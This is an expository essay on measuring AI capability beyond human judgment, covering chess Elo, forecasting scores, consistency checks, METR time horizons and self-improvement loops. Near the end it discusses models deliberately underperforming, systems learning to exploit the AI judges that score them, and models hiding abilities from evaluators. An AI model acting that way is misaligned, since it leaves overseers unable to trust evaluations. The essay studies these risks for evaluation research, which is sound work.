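He also describes how AI can make judging harder. Suppose a reader sees only the sum of a document's quality and its polish. The sum is a useful guide to quality as long as good authors also tend to produce polished work. Once AI gives every document the same high polish, polish no longer helps the reader find the good ones. Cunningham expects reputation to matter less for internal properties, which AI systems can check directly, and more for external ones. A bakery owner who can't tell whether a contract will hold up can still ask how earlier contracts from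 the same system fared.

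## Contests and real outcomes: chess and forecasting

A record of past results doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the work. Chess programs have had such a record for decades, and it stayed informative after they became better at chess than everyone who could have judged their moves.

Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, asks how someone in 1970 might have measured the progress of chess programs. Mac Hack VI, a program of that era, had won some tournaments but couldn't compete with grandmasters. Grandmasters could have graded the programs' moves, and for decades their grades would have ranked the programs roughly correctly. By the late 1990s, though, the moves grandmasters preferred weren't always the ones that won games. A decade later every engine was better than the best humans, and a grandmaster would have marked some good moves as mistakes because he didn't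 understand them. The grandmaster is a human example of Dorner and colleagues' weak judge, which ranks candidates backwards in the same way.

A grandmaster who lost to an engine might not have been able to tell whether it was slightly or vastly better than him. Programmers avoided this problem by having engines play one another. According to Manheim, this is how people know that engines took about a decade after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 to become far better than the best humans.

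### How Elo ratings work

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which depend only on the results of games. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, A's expected score per game is

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

If A leads by 400 rating points, its expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91 per game. Over 100 games, A should score about 91 points, for example from 85 wins, 12 draws and 3 losses.

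After each game, a player's rating changes, commonly by 20 times the difference between their actual and expected scores. If A wins, A gains 20 × (1 − 0.91) = 1.8 points and B loses the same number. If B wins, B gains 18.2. When the 400-point gap is right, these changes cancel out over many games. When it is too small, A wins more than expected and the gap grows. A simple program can apply the rules of chess to determine who won, so nobody has to understand why A's moves are good.

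The formula also shows why a grandmaster can't measure a very strong engine by playing it. He would expect to score 1 point in 100 games against an engine rated 800 points above him, and a tenth of a point against one rated 1,200 points above him. He would lose nearly every game to both, but the stronger engine would score about 91 percent against the weaker one.

Elo ratings avoid the need for a judge only when something else determines the winner. GDPval-AA uses Elo ratings, but a panel of AI judges still decides the winner.

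Even in chess, a rating measures strength only against the opponents a player has met. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. All three end up with the same rating, and the formula wrongly predicts an even contest between any two of them. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) cites research on Go in which a superhuman program lost to simple strategies designed specifically to beat it, a weakness that ordinary games had not exposed.

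### Letting events settle the score

Most work, unlike chess, has no opponent and no rules for winning. In forecasting, real events provide a similar test. A forecaster gives the probability that something will happen by a certain date, and people then check whether it did.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one AI system gives an 80 percent chance that a mill will miss a delivery before June, and another gives 60 percent. If the mill misses one, the first system scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and the second scores 0.16. If it doesn't, they score 0.64 and 0.36, so the more confident system gets the worse score. Someone who answers 50 percent to every question always scores 0.25.

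A forecaster can't expect to improve their Brier score, where lower is better, by exaggerating. If the true chance is 70 percent, a forecast of 70 percent scores 0.21 on average, while a forecast of 90 percent scores 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. An AI judge biased toward confident prose might still reward the 90 percent forecast.

A single event is weak evidence of skill, and luck can still strongly affect the results of a full tournament. For example, two forecasters might answer 50 questions about unrelated events, each with a 70 percent chance of happening. If one always answers 70 percent and the other always answers 60 percent, the worse forecaster still finishes ahead more than a fifth of the time. With 500 questions, this happens less than 1 percent of the time.

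The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup, that is open to people and AI systems. In September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports. On 20 August, AI systems had held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. A year earlier he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and he now thinks they are close. (He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that came third in the spring Cup.)

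A separate Metaculus comparison has ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as AI systems, or bots. It scores the two sides' combined forecasts against each other in points, with zero meaning they did equally well. In the second quarter of 2025, the ten best bots trailed the professionals by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had fallen to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and 0.26 by summer. If the two teams had been equally skilled, chance would have produced a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94 percent of the time.

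The summer results therefore give no reason to think the professional team was better, though variation between questions could have hidden a modest advantage for either side. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot. Wilson also found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so adding weaker forecasters made the team worse, as adding weaker judges did in Hossain and colleagues' mixed panel.

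Other evidence supports this. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI models had likely matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, disagrees in *Not So Fast*. It cites Metaculus' statement that professionals had beaten the bots by a large margin in every quarterly contest, which was a fair description of early 2025 but not of 2026. Its stronger objection is that Metaculus' questions are short-term, and a good record on three-month forecasts may not carry over to ten-year ones.

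Profits give another score that needs no judge. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. Alexander believes him. But founders whose systems lost money have less reason to mention it, and nobody can say how much of the gain was luck without knowing how many tried.

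Evaluators can measure forecasting accuracy without human labels, much as they can check proofs, though with forecasts they have to wait for the outcomes. People write the questions and settle unclear cases, but they don't have to judge the forecasts.

### Finding contradictions before the outcome is known

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr evaluate models before the outcomes are known by checking their answers against rules that correct answers must obey whatever the truth turns out to be. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50 percent chance of getting through the group stage. A model that breaks such a rule has made an error, even if nobody can tell which answer is wrong.

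Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the probability of an event and, separately, of its opposite. The two probabilities should add up to 100 percent, but GPT-3.5's total was off by more than 20 percentage points on 52.6 percent of the pairs, and GPT-4's on 10.9 percent. GPT-4 seriously violated a harder rule about conditional probabilities in 58.8 percent of cases. Both models are now very old, but the method also works on new ones.

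Checking for consistency also reveals faults in systems that are far better than people. Rotating the board changes nothing in chess positions without pawns or castling, yet the engine Leela Chess Zero sometimes gave the rotated position a very different evaluation. In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's winning chances at 68 percent and recommended a move, then put them at zero once Black had played it. Such failures were rare, and letting the engine search eight times as many positions reduced their frequency by a factor of three to seven. A tournament would have shown that Leela was superhuman without revealing that this move was a blunder.

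Some rules require a judgment about what people want. In 78 of 1,560 bail decisions, GPT-3.5 denied bail to a suspect but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse. Calling this an error assumes that a worse record should never help a suspect. Almost everyone would agree with that rule, and once people accept it, a program can check any number of decisions against it.

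Passing these checks doesn't show that a forecaster has any skill. Suppose an event of a certain kind happens in 80 cases out of 100, and each of three forecasters gives the same pair of probabilities every time, one that it happens and one that it doesn't.

| Event | Opposite | Sum | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 110% | 0.165 |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 80% | 100% | 0.52 |

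The first forecaster contradicts itself but is the most accurate. The second would always pass this check, even with no information about the world. The third also passes, although its probabilities are exactly the wrong way round. Fluri and colleagues accept that finding no contradictions doesn't mean there are no errors.

Consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures contradictions by how much a trader could earn from them. If a model gives both main American parties a 60 percent chance of winning the presidency, a trader can sell it a ticket on each party for 60 cents, with each ticket paying $1 if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. On questions with known answers, models that a trader could earn less from had better Brier scores. For some consistency rules,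 the correlation was above 0.9.

The researchers then built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove the contradictions. It became more consistent on the rules it had adjusted for, but not on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. Consistency seems to be a by-product of good forecasting, and a developer who trains for it directly may remove the contradictions that reveal errors without fixing the errors. An evaluator who relies on these checks would benefit from keeping some of the rules secret.

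### Models that set each other problems

Contests and contradictions can be combined. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, had eight language models write mathematics problems for one another and argue about the answers. They wanted a method that would still work when people can neither write hard enough problems nor check whole solutions. It has four steps:

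1. A model writes a problem and its own solution. The other models look for faults, and the problem is valid only if no objection to it or its solution succeeds.
2. Every other model tries to solve the problem.
3. The author either accepts a solution or points to a specific error in it. The two models can then debate the alleged error for up to five turns each.
4. The remaining models vote on whether the error is real. If they don't agree unanimously, a person decides.

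The person only has to settle a narrow question, not certify a complete solution. For example, they might decide whether a counterexample contradicts step 12. A solver wins if its solution survives. A formula like Elo's then uses the wins and losses to estimate each solver's strength and each problem's difficulty.

The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Phi 4, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale. Each wrote one problem in each of 44 areas of mathematics, which gave 352 problems and 2,464 attempted solutions. The human adjudicators, who all had advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science, spent about 90 hours on the disputes.

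The resulting order of the models had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.85 with their order on three human-made mathematics contests, where 1 would mean the same order. The eight models fell into three groups: four leading ones, three smaller or older ones, and GPT-3.5 in last place. A method that found these groups but ordered the models within each group at random would average 0.83 against a contest with the same groups. The correlation is therefore good evidence that the method separates strong models from weak ones, but it gives almost no information about whether the method can rank the leading ones.

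Marro and colleagues also tested adjudicators much weaker than the models in the dispute. They replaced the people with each of the eight models in turn, and the rankings hardly changed (rank correlation of at least 0.98). Even GPT-3.5, the worst solver by far, was a reliable adjudicator. Using a newer model's verdicts as the truth, they found that the models' criticisms were right 88 to 96 percent of the time, while their solutions were right 16 to 99 percent of the time. Dorner and colleagues' factor-of-two limit therefore doesn't seem to apply to the weaker solvers. However, the human adjudicators were free to use language models, so their verdicts may not have been independent of AI opinion.

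A flawed solution counts as correct if no model notices the mistake. To estimate how common this is, the researchers looked for pairs of surviving solutions to the same problem that contradict each other, since at least one of them must be wrong. They found contradictions in 4.2 percent of pairs overall, in 14 to 18 percent of pairs that included GPT-3.5, and in at most 0.4 percent of pairs of leading models. They suggest that the method misses fewer errors as models improve. That may be true, but Kim and colleagues found that leading models tend to make the same mistakes, and two solutions with the same mistake don't contradict each other.

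The method could work outside mathematics wherever someone can check a fault by looking at a small part of the work. Marro and colleagues mention algorithm design as one such area. Some faults in a contract can also be checked this way. If a critic objects that the bakery's draft sets no deadline for reporting bad flour, anyone can check by reading it. But if the critic objects that an arbitrator would refuse to enforce the penalty for late delivery, an adjudicator can only predict the arbitrator's decision, and two fluent models could argue about it for a long time. If the critic objects that the tone will offend the mill, the answer depends on the people there.

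Because the models choose the problems in this contest, a model does well as an author by finding ones that others fail to solve, whether or not anyone wants the solutions. A contest in contract drafting might end up covering only unusual disputes between shipping companies, and the winner might be no better than its rivals at drafting a contract to buy flour. People could limit this by choosing the topics, as the researchers did with the 44 areas.

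### Whether the winner is useful

Winning a contest is useful only if people care about the contest. The strongest chess engine is probably the most useful for a professional preparing for a tournament. A beginner may learn more from a weaker program that explains its moves, and neither program's rating indicates how well it teaches. Forecasting is more widely useful, but accurate forecasts about elections or car sales don't help a bakery owner decide whether to sign a contract.

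She wants to know how likely a shortage is if she signs with this mill, and how likely it is if she signs with another. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but lists conditional questions like hers among the remaining challenges. Conditional questions are harder to score because if she signs with the first mill, she will never find out what would have happened with the second, so half of the advice goes untested.

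A useful forecast can also score badly because someone acted on it. Suppose an AI system gives a 90 percent chance that the mill will miss a delivery, so the bakery's owner orders a month early. The delivery arrives on time, and the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81, even though it prevented a shortage. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks aren't suited to predictions that influence their own outcome.

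Evaluators sometimes compare the candidate with human opinion even when the outcome is available. Manheim imagines an AI system that detects cancer on scans where no human can see it. Suppose radiologists correctly find cancer on 50 of 1,000 scans, and the system flags those 50 and 20 more. Judged by the radiologists' labels, the system has raised 20 false alarms and only 71 percent of its warnings are right. A year later, 15 of the 20 extra patients have a cancer that any doctor can diagnose, so 93 percent of the warnings were right and the radiologists had missed 15 cases. Manheim doubts that anyone would go back and check, but he may be too pessimistic, since some breast-screening programmes already record cancers that appear between screenings.

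Treatment is harder to judge. If the system recommends a drug that doctors consider unsafe for a patient, they will normally refuse to give it. The patient gets the usual drug, and no later check can reveal how the other one would have worked. A chess engine's strange-looking move can be tested because the engine plays it itself and a lost game harms nobody. In Manheim's milder example, self-driving cars have a lower measured accident rate than people, but they have to obey the speed limit, so nobody knows whether they could drive safely at much higher speeds.

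Doctors could test an unfamiliar treatment that an AI system recommends in a trial, giving it to some patients and the usual treatment to others. The outcomes would count as new human labels. But reviewers have to approve the trial before there are any results, so they have only their own judgment of whether the treatment is reasonable. They might start with recommendations where a mistake would do little harm, and allow riskier ones if the early results are good. The system would then build a record, as a chess engine does, though a good record with mild drugs is limited evidence about a treatment that every doctor would refuse.

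## Measuring AI research ability when human answers run out

Researchers who set problems for an AI system usually solve them first, so they can mark its answers without waiting to see how events turn out. This becomes difficult when the system makes fewer mistakes than they do.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) encountered this difficulty in *TheoPhysEval*, which tests AI systems on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems. Specialists supplied the problems and their solutions, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and a computer, got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 right, and the open model GLM 5.3 got 21.

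Answers in physics are often formulas, and one formula can be written in many equivalent ways. Chandra and colleagues asked for numbers instead, because they thought that using an AI judge to decide whether a candidate's formula matched the expert's would introduce errors of its own. One problem concerns the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid. The candidate had to calculate the rate for two particular masses, which left little for a judge to interpret.

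At first, Astra seemed to have answered several more problems incorrectly. When the researchers looked closely at these answers and consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. The experts corrected the errors, and Astra's answers were right in every case.

Left uncorrected, these mistakes would have cost the strongest candidate the most, as happens when an AI judge's own answers serve as the key.

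The experts settled these disputes, but they needed Astra's answers to know where to look. A physicist can recheck a calculation once someone questions it, even if she got it wrong the first time. But if Astra and an expert made the same mistake, their answers would agree and nobody would have a reason to investigate. Some of the experts had used AI tools on their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

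Open problems have no human solution that anyone could correct. In *OpenProblemBench* (2026), seven models each attempted 82 open problems, and one of the seven, GLM 5.3, evaluated all 574 submissions. It therefore marked its own work and that of Astra, which had solved more than twice as many of the physicists' problems. Finding a flaw in an attempted proof may be much easier for GLM 5.3 than solving the problem, in which case Dorner and colleagues' factor-of-two limit wouldn't apply. Testing this would require human verdicts on a sample of the submissions.

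### Time horizons and tasks that are hard to score

Developers and outside testers also want to measure research ability for safety reasons. An AI system that could do AI research without people might speed up the development of its successors so much that people could no longer check them properly.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, has an AI system attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

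$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs to complete the task, $h$ is the system's horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The system has an even chance of completing a task whose length equals its horizon. If $h$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 1, the system completes 67 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

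METR times people who have about five years of relevant experience on average but don't already know the project. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is therefore best thought of as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer. Someone who already knew the code might finish much sooner.

People don't have to judge whether the system's work is useful, but they still have to be timed doing the tasks themselves, which is slow and expensive when the tasks are long. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. As models came closer to solving all the tasks, the results also began to depend more on how METR analysed them. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent and affected earlier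 models less.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much errors in the human times matter. An error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a ten-hour horizon might be about 4 hours or 23. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount doesn't affect how fast horizons grow. An error that grows with task length would affect the growth rate. Timing more skilled people on the harder tasks could cause such an error, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had done this.

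METR has since added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' research-related abilities are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding, where a program can check the result.

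Many parts of research have no such check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its own researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. These researchers are the people who would use such evaluations, so their verdict is strong evidence about usefulness. It is weaker evidence about ability, because a design could be good in a way they didn't recognise. In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, so skill at coding doesn't guarantee equal skill at judging.

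METR has also tried to measure how much models help researchers, without asking anyone's opinion. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. It randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

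Because everyone in this pilot had an AI system, METR avoided the problem of developers refusing to work without one. But the design can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, and it covers only one task. Testing another model the same way would require new participants or more time from the existing ones.

Even people with inside access can find the evidence hard to interpret. Newsroom America reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal records and concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily form their own view.

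### Judging experiments by their results

Deciding which research is worth doing seems to be a matter of opinion, so one way to test a model's judgment is to compare it with that of experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Experienced researchers had judged the same pairs, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores, and the benchmark kept only the verdicts they felt strongly about. Estimated human agreement was 77 percent, while Claude Fable 5 scored 60 percent. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than chance. It would also have lost marks for preferring a proposal that the researchers had underrated.

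*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) instead scores a choice of experiments by what the experiments achieve. Its eight AI research tasks are private, but in a similar task published as an example, the researcher must choose 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small language model on the selection, and the score depends on how well that model predicts other text in the nine languages.

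The candidate only describes experiments and interprets the results. A separate AI system, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code for every candidate, so the candidate's programming skill should have little effect on the score. The candidate sees its scores on one dataset, but its final score comes from a second, hidden dataset. Each attempt may use 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

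Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding system and budget. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret them. The best human attempt at each task became the standard for comparison:

$$\text{compute multiplier}=\frac{\text{expert's computing hours to reach a score}}{\text{candidate's computing hours to reach it}}$$

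The multiplier is the time the expert took to reach a score divided by the time the candidate took to reach the same score. The score used is the final score of whichever attempt ended lower. If the expert finishes with a given score after 40 hours and the candidate reaches it after 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times per task and averaged the results. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

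Efficient use of computing can replace a judge's opinion as the measure of research ability because the expert and the candidate start with the same data, coding system and hardware. Apart from luck, most of the difference in how quickly they improve should come from the experiments they choose. An experiment earns credit if it works and wastes hours if it fails, whether it looks odd or fashionable, so no grader has to understand why it was a good idea.

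This depends on having a score that everyone accepts, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the models in four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts had also worked with the scores visible, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with people who couldn't see them either.

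*TasteVal* also leaves out the choice of which problems to solve. Chandra and colleagues have the impression that agents are still poor at this in physics and that, when asked for new problems, they concentrate on details a person might find uninteresting. Measuring saved computing time would not settle whether this impression is right, because that depends on what interests physicists.

In *TasteVal*, an auditor built on Opus 5.5 looks for cheating, such as training on data reserved for validation, and people confirm each case it flags. This protects candidates from false accusations but can't reveal cheating that the auditor missed. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from four leading models, including Opus 5.5.

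### What goes wrong when an AI judge guides improvement

A score can also guide a system's development. Many AI systems now help to improve themselves by revising their answers, generating their own training data or rewriting the software around them. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers on such systems. They treat every loop of this kind as a claim that "some signal can substitute for human judgment", and rank the signals by how far a developer can trust them:

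1. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, accept no false result if they work as intended.
2. Tests and other ways of running the work are reliable but incomplete.
3. Learned judges, including AI judges, are limited by their own competence, and the system being improved can learn to exploit them.
4. A model's own confidence, or its agreement with itself, is the cheapest signal and the easiest to fool.

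Chen, Wang and Qu found that systems show stronger improvement when they use signals nearer the top. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) points out that they call this a qualitative pattern and that they sorted the papers mainly by applying rules to titles and abstracts. Improvement is also easier to demonstrate where a good check exists, so part of the pattern may come from what researchers can measure. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) found that 31 of 45 self-improving systems relied on targets a machine could check.

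When a system trains hard against a learned judge, its real quality improves at first, then falls as it learns what the judge rewards. If the system and the judge are the same model, training can also reinforce its errors. Suppose a model assigns high confidence to 100 answers, 80 of them right, and trains on all 100. Training raises its confidence in the 20 wrong answers as well as the 80 right ones, so its rating of itself rises while its accuracy stays the same.

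In one experiment in the survey, models criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside evidence. The amount they changed each round fell by 55 percent, and they mostly reworded what they had. A single outside check in the third round got them making progress again. Other systems set their own practice problems and drift toward a narrow range of problems that earns rewards.

A reliable signal doesn't prevent every failure. In one case, a model trained on code with an objective check for correctness improved and then collapsed, sometimes to a success rate near zero. A system can also keep improving at something that no longer matters, such as drafting flour contracts for a bakery that has started milling its own. Chen, Wang and Qu argue that a system can't detect this from its own scores, because the scores are based on the assumption that the goal is still the right one.

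They conclude that loops degrade without outside evidence, but that any practical system can have some. Nobody has established how much is enough. For an AI judge of usefulness, the open question is how many human labels it needs and how often it needs new ones.

### Abilities that a usefulness score leaves out

An AI system can have abilities that are of no use to the people scoring it. Those people may not want an ability, such as skill at breaking into computers, or may not recognise it, as when Astra's correct answers looked wrong. They may also never have asked for it. For example, a bakery owner who uses a system only for contracts will not discover that it can find security holes in her bank's software.

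When a model refuses a task, its score can be a poor measure of its ability. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight *TasteVal* tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated this as missing data instead of a failure. Its average multiplier (a geometric mean) on the other seven tasks was 2.25. Counting the refused task with a multiplier of 0.01 would have lowered that average to about 1.1. Someone who wanted help with that task would have good reason to rate the model lower. But the refusal doesn't show that the model couldn't do the task, and another user might find a way to get around the refusal.

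The way evaluators run a test can also make a model seem less capable than it is. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its estimated efficiency rose by 38 percent, although the confidence interval included no change. A model might also do badly on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming deliberately. AI judges can therefore help with safety evaluation, but this kind of review works only if the model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing.

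For all these reasons, a low usefulness score is weak evidence that a candidate lacks a dangerous ability. Suppose evaluators think there is a 50 percent chance that a model can break into a certain kind of computer system. If it can, its scores on ordinary work would reveal this 40 percent of the time, and if it can't, they never would. After scores that reveal nothing, the chance that it has the ability is still

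$$\frac{0.5\times0.6}{0.5\times0.6+0.5\times1}=0.375$$

Evaluators can reply that they don't need a usefulness score to test for a dangerous ability. They can give the model the dangerous task and see whether it succeeds. To test whether a model can break into a computer, for example, they could hide a password on a test machine and check whether the model returns it. Capability then means success at a stated task, so the argument that an AI judge can only forecast what people want doesn't apply. Suppose evaluators start with a 50 percent chance that the model has the ability, and the test would reveal that ability 95 percent of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 5 percent.

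METR's pre-release tests of new models include both tasks that are easy to score and tasks that are harder to score. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used a limited-budget version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, which can be scored by time. It also used an open-ended research project with a written report and a test of conceptual argument, which are both harder to score. After testing Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) was confident that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It was less certain about whether the model could fully automate AI research, though it thought this unlikely.

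Direct tests cover only the dangers somebody has thought of, and evaluators still have to interpret a failed attempt. The 95 percent in the example is an estimate. Evaluators could check it on models already known to have the ability, but a newer model may refuse more often, need a different setup, or be better at hiding what it can do.
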